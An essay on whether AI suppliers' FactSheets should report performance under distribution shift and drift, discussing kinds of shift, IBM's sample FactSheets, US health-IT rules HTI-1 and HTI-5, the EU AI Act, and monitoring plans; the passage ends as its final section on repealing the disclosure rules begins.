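# Whether AI service documentation should ask about performance under distribution shift and drift, and how the answers can be checked

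## The questions a FactSheet asks about drift, and the terms they use

A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an artificial intelligence (AI) service answers a standard set of questions about the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and about the history of its data and models. Researchers at IBM proposed it in 2018. They use "AI service" to mean a function that customers reach through the cloud, typically through an application programming interface (API). For example, a customer might send a recording and receive a transcript. The supplier trains the models and runs the computation, and the customer sees only the output. One service may use several models, as when a speech translator chains a recogniser, a translator and a speech synthesiser.

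One group of FactSheet questions deals with drift. A model learns from data from a particular time and place, and is then used on data from other times and places, where it may do worse. The deployer, the organisation that uses the service, has good reason to want to know how much worse. But the supplier may not know, and others may be unable to check its answers.

### A declaration of conformity, minus the standard

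*Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) calls its document a supplier's declaration of conformity, or SDoC, after a kind of paperwork common in telecommunications and transport. The name FactSheet came later. According to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a supplier uses a conventional SDoC to give written assurance that a product, process or service meets a standard or technical regulation. The supplier may rely on confidence in its own quality control, or on tests that it ran or commissioned. No outside laboratory has to take part. NIST slides describe the SDoC as by far the most common way of assessing products for the global market. They add that the supplier needs evidence for the claim, and that other parties can challenge a declaration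 once it is public.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17050-1 sets requirements for a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier has to give a unique identification, the issuer's name and contact details, and a description of the object, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Conformity assessment*. The contents list in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 17050-1:2010* also includes a clause on the continuing validity of the declaration. Drift would be relevant to that clause, because a statement that was true of a service in January may be false by June.

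The analogy with an ordinary SDoC is weaker for drift, though. An SDoC declares conformity to a requirement that exists before the supplier signs, and no such requirement existed for drift. Hind and colleagues write that a testing protocol should cover how sensitive a model's performance is to drift, and that they know of no standard for conducting such tests. In this block, the supplier therefore gives a good deal of information without declaring conformity to any particular standard. The team saw this as temporary and expected later declarations to cite standard test protocols in place of free description. They also proposed that the whole document be voluntary, trusting competition to lead suppliers to fill it in.

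The name changed in a revision. *FactSheets*, the 2019 journal version by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, kept the questions on drift and added a rule that any change to the service prompts a new version of its FactSheet. The supplier may add test results to the record but never remove them.

### The questions

The "Concept Drift" block has six questions and a space for comments. It is in the safety part of the questionnaire, beside explainability and fairness. The IBM team put it there because they see the main uncertainty in machine learning as an unknown mismatch between the training data and the data on which one would ideally train.

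The block opens with "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" The supplier should also describe any relevant tests and their results. This question is the only one of the six that also appears in the body of the paper, in a list of a dozen sample items, so the team presumably thought it mattered most.

Next the supplier states whether the system updates its behaviour from newly ingested data. Follow-up items cover whether users upload the data or an automated process generates it, whether its patterns stay largely static, whether retraining is automatic or has a human in the loop, and whether there are any performance guarantees or bounds. A supplier could read the last item as being about a bound on what an update may do or a bound on performance in general, and the intended meaning is unclear from the paper.

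To answer the monitoring question, the supplier describes how it tests and monitors the service for "model or performance drift over time", and again gives any results. Performance drift is a change over time in how well a service does its task, whatever the cause.

The next question is how one can check the service for correct, expected output when new data arrives. It is the vaguest of the six. "New data" might mean additional training data, new records in a database that the service consults, or new inputs, and each needs a different check.

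The supplier also states whether the service allows a comparison of training data with usage data, and whether it alerts the user to differences. The deployer might therefore get a tool as well as documentation. In answer to the last question, the supplier states whether it tests the service periodically, whether those tests cover bias and fairness, and how the measured values have changed over time.

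Other items relevant to drift, on the dates of model updates and the effect of each update on performance, are under "Lineage", the part on data and model history. Under the instructions at the head of the questionnaire, "N/A" and "Proprietary" are valid answers.

### Kinds of shift

The heading names one thing and the questions cover several, so the terms need some sorting out. Write $x$ for an input, such as a fingerprint image or a loan application, and $y$ for the correct answer to it. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in the environment where the model works. Distribution shift is another name for the same thing:

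$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

Any joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not, so the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base changes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model errs on 2% of older customers and 20% of younger ones. With nine older customers to every younger one, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If the split becomes even, the overall rate rises to 11%, although the model and its error rate within each group are unchanged.

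In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The standard example is diagnosis, which the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Diseases cause symptoms, and a disease can become more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a model catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients are sick, it raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If the epidemic recedes and only 100 are sick, the same model raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% are correct.

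In concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes over time, so the right answer for the same input changes. One of the textbook's examples is what counts as fashionable. The correct label for the same photograph of a coat may be different after a few years. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that estimate what students know, rates concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because $P(y\mid x)$ is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

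Real shifts don't always fit neatly into one of these categories. In the epidemic example, the probability that a flagged patient is sick fell from two thirds to 15%, so $P(y\mid x)$ changed as well. Whether this counts as label shift or as something else depends on which factoring one treats as basic. Moreno-Torres and colleagues decide by causal direction. They allow covariate shift only where the inputs determine the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the answer produces the inputs, as disease produces symptoms. In 2012 they also listed cases in which both factors change at once, which they then considered impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to intuitive appeal and computational convenience, and notes the criticism that neither is enough by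 itself for common tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still uses the three-way division.

The heading "Concept Drift" is left over from a looser use of the term and is best read as covering every kind of distribution shift. Researchers who work on data streams commonly apply the term to any change, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, and the IBM team used it in much the same way in 2018. In the 2019 version, the team replaced it with "dataset shift" in the body of the article but kept the heading over the questions. The body still describes dataset shift as a changing relation between features and labels, which is concept drift in the narrow sense.

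### A moving world and a moving model

Even that reading is too narrow, because none of these definitions mentions the model, and two of the six questions are about changes to it. The expected error of a service at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[L(f_t(x),\,y)\right]$$

where $f_t$ is the model in service at that time and $L$ counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Both $P_t$ and $f_t$ carry the subscript, and either can move without the other.

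When only $P_t$ changes, the model stays the same while the world around it changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of a spam filter that works until spammers write messages unlike any it has seen, and a shop's recommender that goes on offering Santa hats long after Christmas. When only $f_t$ changes, the supplier has retrained or replaced the model, but customers still call the same service at the same address. This is a silent update if the supplier does not publicly tie the change to a named version and date. A supplier avoids silent updates by selling access to a snapshot, a single fixed and identifiable version of the model.

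A deployer who watches only the error rate may see the same rise whether the world has changed or an update has made the model worse. The fix for a changed world is a newer model, while the fix for a bad update is to restore the old one. The drift question about newly ingested data concerns $f_t$, the one comparing training and usage data concerns $P_t$, and the monitoring question covers both without separating them.

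Hind and colleagues wrote sample FactSheets for two invented services at opposite extremes of how often the model changes. One service verifies fingerprints for door locks, using an algorithm (v1.7) that dates from April 2010 and went online as a cloud service in August 2017. If that algorithm had performed worse by 2018, the cause would have to be a change in the world, because the algorithm itself had stayed the same. The other service finds trending topics on social media and builds a new model for every query. Its supplier issues a new FactSheet with each service update, typically every six months, so one FactSheet covers all the models built between updates. For a service like this, the 2019 rule that every change requires a new FactSheet could apply only to the code that builds the models.

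### Two questions in one sentence

The question about expected performance also combines two quite different requests, one about "unseen data" and one about "data with different distributions", though the phrases sound like two degrees of one thing.

An ordinary test uses data that the model has not seen but that comes from the same source as its training data. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) describes the ideal case as shuffling the entire dataset and then splitting it into training and test sets. Any supplier who has tested a model on held-out data can report the result. The fingerprint supplier does so in the performance section of its FactSheet, using the public collection FVC2002 DB1. The equal error rate, measured at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent, is 3.7%. At the strictest setting, with no false matches, the service rejects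 12.4% of genuine attempts.

The request about "different distributions" can't be answered until it names a distribution, because expected performance is an average over one. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but the meanings of the two labels are swapped. A classifier that was right 95% of the time is then right 5% of the time. Data on which the classifier does slightly better than before can also have a different distribution, so almost any figure a supplier gave would be correct for some distribution. The question becomes meaningful once it specifies, for example, images from a different make of sensor, or the hands of bricklayers.

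The ordinary test should not replace the rest. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and much else unrelated to the disease. Shuffling and splitting those samples would have produced an excellent score on unseen data, but a clinic could have learned almost nothing from that score about how well the test would work on its patients.

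Arnold and colleagues partly specified the data in their 2019 text, which recommends that a FactSheet describe the demographics of the training and test sets and report outcomes for each group of interest. They did not change the wording of the question.

### Four kinds of answer

What a supplier can write in reply falls into four kinds, and they commit the supplier to different things.

- A record of a past test states what the supplier measured, on which data, with which version and when.
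- A description of a procedure states what the supplier does or plans to do, such as quarterly checks. It carries no result. A supplier can carry out its checks faithfully on a service that gets worse every quarter.
- A prediction for a named population states how the service will do on data that the supplier identifies but may never have tested.
- A guarantee binds the supplier to a level of performance. Arnold and colleagues suggest that FactSheets could form the basis of service level agreements, the contracts in which such promises usually appear.

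The answers in the two sample FactSheets sort as follows.

| Subject of the question | Fingerprint service | Trending-topics service |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on unseen or different data | Prediction: "extremely poor performance" with other types of sensor, some degradation for people with frequent cuts on their hands | "N/A", because each query gets its own model |
| Updates from new data; guarantees | Procedure: will retrain for v1.8 with images from customers. No guarantee | "N/A" |
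| Monitoring for drift | "Proprietary" | Procedure: no deliberate monitoring, but the supplier tracks its metrics for each use |
| Checks when new data arrives | None of the four: no new data up to v1.7 | "N/A" |
| Comparing training and usage data | "No": there is no such procedure | "N/A" |
| Periodic tests | Procedure: quarterly spot checks at customers' sites. The record is confidential | Procedure: the same tracking of metrics |

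The table contains no error rates and no guarantee. Hind and colleagues say that the examples are fictitious and that a real supplier should go into much more detail, so the samples are not evidence of how suppliers behave. But the samples do show that a supplier could complete the block, within the rules, without reporting any numbers.

The fingerprint supplier's prediction is the most useful entry. A builder of access systems for construction sites would learn from it to choose another service. But "extremely poor" could describe a service that turns away one genuine user in five or four in five, and the supplier cites no test, although the question invites one. It may have had none to cite, because other parts of the FactSheet show that it tested the service on call-centre employees, its own staff and other office workers in its building, who probably did not include people with cut hands.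 Both of the supplier's warnings describe covariate shift. It addresses concept drift only in a closing comment that the general characteristics of fingerprints do not change over time, which may well be true but does not help a customer with the wrong sensor.

Two of its other answers raise problems when read against the rest of the document. The supplier says it has added no new data up to v1.7, evidently taking "new data" to mean training data. But every customer uploads a database of its own people's fingerprints, and a lock manufacturer would surely want to know how to check the service after enrolling a few hundred more people. The supplier also says it will retrain on new images for v1.8, but it states in the security section that it keeps usage data only when a user gives negative feedback and agrees to the reuse, and that it deletes the samples after retraining. If both statements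 hold, the new images will come only from people who complained, and nobody will be able to repeat a test on them after retraining. The supplier is also inconsistent about what it keeps secret. Under "Lineage", it answers "Proprietary" to the question of when it last updated its models, although it gives the exact date of v1.7 on the first page.

The trending-topics supplier's four "N/A"s are harder to accept. Its service fits a new model to fresh social media data for every query, which is clearly updating on newly ingested data. The supplier also warns, in the general safety part, that biases in the data may shift with the seasons and with a platform's user base and features, which describes distribution shift. At the end of each year, it publishes that year's popular topics, their popularity over time, and its own predictions at different moments. This record shows how the models performed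 on data that did not exist when they made the predictions, so it would have answered the question about unseen data far better than "N/A". However, the supplier appears to choose the topics at the year's end from among those that became popular, so the record would omit forecasts about topics that did not.

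## The case for asking suppliers, for results or for a plan

The case for asking suppliers about drift rests on four claims. Models often do worse on data unlike their training data. The supplier knows what the training data were and how past tests went, but the buyer doesn't. When sellers know more than buyers, the market tends to reward poor products. If every supplier has to answer the same question, buyers can compare the answers and choose better.

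Arnold and colleagues make much of this argument. They expect FactSheets to reduce the "information asymmetry between supplier and consumer", and they note that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate the AI services on the market. People who accept the argument still disagree about what the supplier should provide. Some want measured results on outside data. Others think a supplier can say little of value about data it has never seen, and would rather have its plan for monitoring the service and responding if it gets worse.

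### How often performance falls

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give several examples in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a paper on when institutions may rely on what AI systems infer about people. Image classifiers did worse on newly collected pictures than on the original test pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Language models did worse as language changed over time. Pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays varied in accuracy between hospitals, apparently in part because they could pick up signs of which hospital an image came from. As with the blood test for older men, a random split of the data would not expose this shortcut.

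These are only examples, and failures are more likely than successes to be chosen as examples. They show that performance falls often enough to ask about, but they don't give a general rate of decline or show how far a particular service's performance will fall. Some uses also have a stronger basis than others. Mukundan and colleagues view systems that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina favourably, because the disease produces visible signs in the retina, but they still want evidence from the clinic that will use the system.

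A buyer can't rely on the service itself to warn them when its answers get worse. Some models output a confidence estimate with each answer, but those estimates can also become inaccurate under distribution shift.

Sometimes the gap between test and use comes from the people using the service. Mukundan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but participants helped by a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources. One reason was that users gave the models incomplete information, so their inputs had a different distribution from the full case descriptions in the test. A supplier could have reported excellent results on several outside datasets without knowing about this problem.

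### Who knows what

The supplier normally has the training data, the test records and the dates of its updates, and it hears complaints from all its customers. A customer of a cloud service has only the outputs and whatever the supplier chooses to publish. Arnold and colleagues add that the two also differ in expertise, since data scientists build these services and software developers tend to buy them.

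But suppliers don't know everything about their own products, since they may have bought a dataset or an entire model from another company. Arnold and colleagues want each of those companies to write its own FactSheet, and they expect customers to pass the demand down the supply chain, as shops do with their suppliers. This can't help if nobody in the chain has the data. ONC (2024), the US office that runs the certification programme for health-record software, gives the example of risk scores that developers take from medical journals. A company that builds such a score into its software may have no access to the original training data, and so be unable to describe the patients in it.

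The deployer also has information that the supplier lacks. The expected error $R_t$ depends on the model $f_t$, which the supplier has, and the distribution $P_t$, from which the deployer receives a stream of inputs. The deployer may also learn the correct answers, sometimes much later. For example, a company that sells a model for predicting sepsis and a hospital that uses it would have to work together to calculate the model's error rate at that hospital.

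So the claim about unequal information holds for a system's past but is much weaker for its future. Suppliers can answer questions about training data and earlier tests, but they have only part of the information needed to answer the FactSheet question about "expected performance". Mukundan and colleagues accordingly require the supplier to provide evidence of what the system can do and where it is known to fail, and the deployer to justify using it on its own population. They add that a supplier's evidence can save deployers from repeating work but cannot replace that local justification.

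### The market for lemons

Arnold and colleagues cite "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car, and Akerlof's main example was the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is good but the buyer can't tell.

An example with invented numbers shows how the mechanism applies to AI services. Suppose half of all suppliers test on outside data and maintain their models, so their services keep performing well for years. Such a service is worth \$100 a month to a buyer and costs \$80 to provide. The other half skip this work, and their services are worth \$40 and cost \$20. If buyers could tell the two apart, they would buy either at a suitable price. Since they can't, they will pay at most the average value, \$70. At that price a careful supplier loses \$10 on every sale, so careful suppliers leave the market. Buyers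 eventually realise that only the poor services remain, and they pay at most \$40.

The collapse depends on the numbers. If $\lambda$ is the share of careful suppliers, buyers will pay up to

$$100\lambda + 40(1-\lambda) = 40 + 60\lambda$$

and careful suppliers can stay as long as this is at least \$80, which means as long as two-thirds or more of suppliers are careful. A market with mostly good products can survive uninformed buyers.

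Real markets also have defences. Akerlof discussed guarantees and brand names, and a buyer of an AI service can usually try it first and cancel later. These defences work well for faults that show up quickly, but drift shows up slowly. A trial in March uses March's data, and if the supplier updates the model in June without saying so, the buyer is no longer using the product it tried. A supplier's reputation suffers only if customers notice the decline, and many deployers don't measure their error rates.

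Arnold and colleagues mention the market for lemons in a single sentence and offer no evidence that poor services have driven out good ones. Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, but a supplier that has never tested its service on outside data is as ignorant as the buyer. The market then fails in a different way, because testing costs money and nobody finds out how the service behaves if buyers can't reward suppliers for testing it. Asking gives suppliers a reason to run tests they would otherwise skip, which is arguably a better argument for asking than the one from the market for lemons.

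### What a standard question adds

Asking suppliers the same question produces comparable answers only if they measure the same thing. The invented model from earlier has an error rate of 3.8% on mostly older customers and 11% on an even mix of older and younger ones. Its supplier reports 3.8%, and a competitor whose model has a 6% error rate on both groups reports 6%. Both reports are true, but a buyer with an even mix of customers would choose the first service and get an error rate of 11% instead of 6%.

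A breakdown by group fixes this example. If $e_g$ is the error rate in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the buyer's own customers, then the buyer can calculate

$$R_{\text{buyer}} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

for each service. The calculation works when only the mix of groups differs. It fails if the error rate within a group changes as well, as it would under concept drift.

Besides asking for results by group, Arnold and colleagues argue that suppliers should not choose the metrics and test conditions, because they might choose ones that make the service look good. They prefer precise common specifications, which would let customers repeat the tests and might make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary. The FactSheet questions on drift contain no such specifications. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) also criticises FactSheets, along with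 model cards (similar documents for single models), for concentrating on what to document and giving little guidance on how to measure it.

Even without common measures, a standard question is useful because it shows buyers which suppliers don't answer. If three suppliers of fingerprint matching report results on several makes of sensor and a fourth writes "Proprietary", a buyer will wonder why. The suppliers with the best results have the most to gain from publishing. Once they do, those with middling results have a reason to publish too, so that buyers don't assume their results are the worst.

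But this pressure depends on honest answers. In the lemons example, a careless supplier will write "tested on external data, no significant loss" if nobody can contradict it, and the buyer will again pay a price based on average quality.

The FactSheet rule against removing test results protects buyers from selective deletion, but it may also discourage testing. A supplier that suspects its service would do badly on a difficult test has a reason to skip the test and answer "Proprietary" instead.

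### Asking for results

The closest legal match to the FactSheet questions is the US rule HTI-1, which ONC finalised in January 2024. The government has since moved to repeal it. The rule applied to companies that supply predictive tools as part of certified health-record software. It would cover a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, or a large language model that drafts clinical notes. For each tool, the company had to provide 31 "source attributes", entries on how it developed and tested the tool and how people should use it. In these entries, "validity" broadly means how accurate the predictions are.

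| FactSheet question | Nearest HTI-1 entries | Could the company mark them unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on unseen data | Validity in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| Performance on data with different distributions | Validity in data from a different source; what those data were, how representative they were, and who ran the test | Yes |
| Updates from new data | Process and frequency of updates | Yes |
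| Monitoring for drift | Process and frequency of monitoring validity over time | No |
| Checks when new data arrives | Validity in local data | Yes |
| Comparing training and usage data | Relevance of the training data to the intended setting | No |
| Periodic tests, including for bias | Process and frequency of monitoring fairness | No |
| | Fairness in local data | Yes |

HTI-1 separates same-source from different-source data more clearly than the FactSheet, which combines them in a single sentence. Under HTI-1, a company therefore could not present an excellent score on held-out data from its own hospital as evidence about other hospitals. The FactSheet offers more on comparing training and usage data, because it includes a question about a tool that alerts the user to differences, whereas HTI-1 required only a written description of how relevant the training data were.

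HTI-1 required a company to describe how and how often it monitored its tool, but did not require it to know how the tool performed on outside data. The entries that a company could mark as unavailable were mainly the results a buyer would most want. (The regulation also let companies mark the update schedule as unavailable, although ONC's chart of the entries doesn't show this.) When a company marked an entry as unavailable, the software had to show users that the information was missing.

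ONC did not require particular measures of validity or set baselines or thresholds, so two companies could report different statistics from different populations and both comply. There was no procedure for testing the answers. A company attested to its certification body that it met the requirements. This is close to an ordinary supplier's declaration, except that the company declared only that it had provided the entries, not how good the tool was.

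The software also had to let selected users record and change entries, partly so that hospitals could fill in the entry on local data with the results of local validation, meaning tests on data from their own patients where the correct answers are known. ONC hoped the rule would lead to more frequent and better documented local evaluation. Suppliers and hospitals know different things, so this approach is sensible if the hospital has the staff to do the work.

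ONC also limited the rule to tools whose developers could answer it. It left out models that learn without labelled examples because it considered many of the entries infeasible for them. It kept large language models in, reasoning that one can readily assess their accuracy because the text they learn from supplies the correct answers (the next word). This is true of next-word prediction but less clearly true of a clinical summary, where the important question may be whether the model turned a "possible drug reaction" into an allergy (an example from Mukundan and colleagues).

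The EU's 2024 AI Act sets similar requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI inside certain regulated products. Under Article 13, the supplier's instructions must state the level of accuracy that the supplier tested for and the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level, and any changes to the system that the supplier settled in advance at the system's first assessment.

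Article 13 thus combines a record of a past test with a prediction. The part about circumstances improves on the FactSheet wording because it prompts the supplier to name particular conditions. A good answer would be "Works poorly with optical sensors below 500 dots per inch." A vague answer such as "performance may vary with image quality" would be easy to write and almost useless. Article 13 does not require the supplier to measure performance under each condition it names.

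Unlike the FactSheet, Article 15 sets requirements for performance as well as disclosure. A high-risk system has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the supplier has to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions. But the Act doesn't put a number on "appropriate", and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which are late.

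The fullest results belong in the technical documentation described in Annex IV. The supplier has to include its testing procedures, information about the test data, signed and dated test reports, the degree of accuracy for specific groups of people, and its declaration of conformity. But this file is for the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. Buyers get the expected accuracy and the warnings, and have no general right to see the rest. If the purpose is to help buyers choose, the best evidence goes to the wrong readers, although officials can ask for the reports and check whether the published accuracy figure has any basis.

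### Asking for a plan

The alternative starts from a doubt about forecasts. A supplier that must state expected performance on data it has never seen has to guess, and readers can mistake a guess in an official document for a finding. Forecasts are especially doubtful for chatbots. Mukundan and colleagues point out that what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's replies and the interface design. Writing down a probability distribution over such conversations gives no reason to think that future conversations will follow it. Without such a reason, they argue, an average benchmark score can't guarantee performance in the intended use.

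A supplier does know what it intends to do, so on this view it should state what it will measure, what result will make it act, and whom it will tell. A useful answer might be that the supplier will check 500 randomly chosen outputs each month against the judgement of two specialists, restore the previous version if more than 8% are wrong, and notify all customers within five working days. "We monitor performance regularly" commits the supplier to almost nothing. Either answer would be acceptable under the FactSheet question on monitoring, which covers how the supplier monitors the service but not thresholds or notification.

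Article 72 of the AI Act is the main legal example. It requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. The supplier must include a monitoring plan in the Annex IV documentation. Article 72 sets no error rate at which the supplier must act. The monitoring is meant to let the supplier judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the "appropriate" accuracy that Article 15 requires but doesn't quantify. Under a separate article, a supplier that finds its system no longer conforms must correct it and inform deployers.

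The EU weakened the common format for these plans in July 2026. The original Act required the European Commission to set a binding template by February 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, and the template is voluntary, according to the regulation's preamble. Lawmakers said this would let suppliers fit monitoring to their own organisations. That flexibility is reasonable across different products, since a maker of medical scanners and a maker of recruitment software need to monitor different things. But it also means that two suppliers of recruitment software may write plans that are hard to compare.

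The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amended Article 113 sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products under EU safety law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 72 presumably has little practical effect before they apply. Suppliers of stand-alone systems will have three months between the deadline for the template and the start of their obligations, instead of the six they would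 have had under the original dates.

The lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready, eight years after the IBM team noted that there was no standard for drift tests.

The law also has a gap that matters for drift. A supplier that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model after it without new obligations, unless the design changes significantly. The model can therefore get steadily worse as its users, their behaviour or their equipment change, without triggering the duty to monitor it.

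Researchers have proposed more detailed plans, which differ in the kind of change they are meant to catch. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes one for US federal agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each system it uses in an administrative action, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when a model update amounts to amending the rule the model applies, and the agency would then have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

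The trigger deals well with silent updates, because an agency couldn't apply it without knowing which version it was running. But it responds only to changes in the model, so the agency would have to rely on the monitoring part of the dossier to catch problems that arise when the model stays fixed and the world changes. Caputo acknowledges that paperwork accumulates, and describes a revision of an air-quality standard that changed one number but took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo expects the dossiers to be less burdensome than this suggests, because an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. However, each evaluation will be less reusable if the system or its inputs change often.

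Windmann and colleagues' robustness card addresses changes in the data. It is for industrial models that work on time series, such as factory sensor readings. The engineers first define the conditions in which the model should work well, for example by setting an acceptable range for each sensor. They split the data by time, so that the model never trains on readings from after the test period, and leave gaps between the parts because neighbouring readings resemble each other. Then they list plausible departures from normal conditions. They prefer real ones, such as a particular machine or batch, and simulate sensor faults or noise where real cases are scarce.

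For each scenario, the engineers calculate how far the data lie from the training data and how much performance falls. With simulated faults, they can also increase the severity step by step and plot the decline. Ideally, they set acceptance thresholds beforehand. The card also covers monitoring, since data outside the defined conditions can be an early sign of drift.

This partly settles the dispute between asking for results and asking for a plan, because the card reports measured performance under named shifts, and operators can monitor for those same shifts. It also replaces the unanswerable question about "different distributions" with a list of shifts. The evidence for the card is still thin. Windmann and colleagues tried it on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. Most of the work was organising the data and scenarios, after which producing the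 card was fairly easy to automate. A real factory may have shifts that nobody thought to list. Windmann and colleagues also say that the card would not be enough by itself for a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The "Validity Case" that Mukundan and colleagues propose is broader and less technical. In it, the institution that relies on an AI system states the exact claim it wants to make, the people and setting the claim concerns, and the evidence that it holds there. The institution also lists the changes that call for a new validation, such as a new model, a different patient population or a different workflow, so the case covers changes in both the model and its setting. It names who can suspend the system and explains how it will reconsider past decisions if the evidence turns out to be wrong. An ordinary monitoring plan could easily omit this reconsideration, which matters a lot to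 people a faulty system has already rejected.

Their hiring example also shows why a good result can mislead. An employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, but the employer only knows how long people stayed if it hired them, so the test includes nobody the old process rejected. The applicants it now wants to judge come from a different, wider population. Even validity in local data, seemingly the most relevant result to ask for, would have this problem. Mukundan and colleagues would not allow automatic rejection until the employer had evidence about the applicants themselves, perhaps from a controlled trial.

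They concede that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases work, and that "a completed template alone provides no assurance". They propose judging the method by whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether decisions improve, and they explicitly reject more documentation as a measure of success.

### What each side holds against the other

Supporters of asking for results object, with good reason, that a buyer learns very little about the product from a plan. In the lemons example, the careless supplier can copy the careful supplier's monitoring plan word for word. Both promise to check 500 outputs a month, and the buyer still can't tell which service is worth \$100 and which is worth \$40. A plan also works only after the service is in use, so the service is in effect tested on the people who suffer its first errors. Finally, the supplier chooses the error rate at which it promises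 to act. If it chooses 40%, it may keep its promise for years while the service performs terribly.

The plan's supporters could reply by adding a financial penalty. If the supplier must refund its customers whenever the error rate passes 8%, a careless supplier can't afford to copy the promise, because it would often have to pay. The plan then helps buyers tell the services apart. But a plan with refunds is a guarantee, and a supplier is unlikely to offer one at a sensible price without first measuring how the service performs. It would also need correct answers from its customers to know when it owed them money.

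The usual objection to asking for results is that they come from the wrong data. For example, the supplier may have tested the model on patients from a different hospital than the buyer's. The figure also applies to only one version of the model, so an update can make it obsolete. Even an accurate and recent figure doesn't oblige anyone to act if performance later falls. A precise number may therefore give a buyer more confidence than it deserves.

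The complaint about guesswork, however, applies to forecasts but not to records of past results. It counts against the FactSheet's "expected performance" and the part of Article 13 on what the deployer can expect. It is a weak objection to the HTI-1 entries, which called for results on data from an identified source and let the company say that it had none. A supplier that reports a 9% error rate at three named hospitals isn't guessing. The buyer has to decide whether its own hospital resembles those three, which it can judge better than the supplier can.

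Suppliers who are allowed to answer "unavailable" can avoid a bad result by never running the test. Supporters of asking for results could prevent this by making outside tests compulsory, but then someone has to decide which outside data count and who pays for them. Asking for plans raises a similar difficulty, because monitoring for errors also needs data with known correct answers.

The fictional fingerprint service shows what each demand would change. A lock manufacturer wants to use it on building sites, but the FactSheet predicts only "a degradation of performance" for people with frequent cuts on their hands. A demand for results would require the supplier to test the service on a few hundred bricklayers and report how often it wrongly rejected them. If the rate were one in four, the manufacturer would buy something else. A demand for a plan would require the supplier to replace its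 "Proprietary" answer on monitoring with the rejection rate at which it will act and a promise to tell its customers. If the manufacturer had only this plan, it might not discover the problem until after fitting the locks. The test result would reveal the problem earlier, but it would give no warning if v1.8, which the supplier plans to retrain on other customers' fingerprints, turned out to be worse for bricklayers than v1.7.

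## The case for not requiring answers

The fullest case against requiring answers comes from ONC, the office that used to require them. On 26 October 2026 it released HTI-5, a rule that removes the 31 source attributes HTI-1 had introduced. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the decision, says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. By then the attributes will have been compulsory for almost two years.

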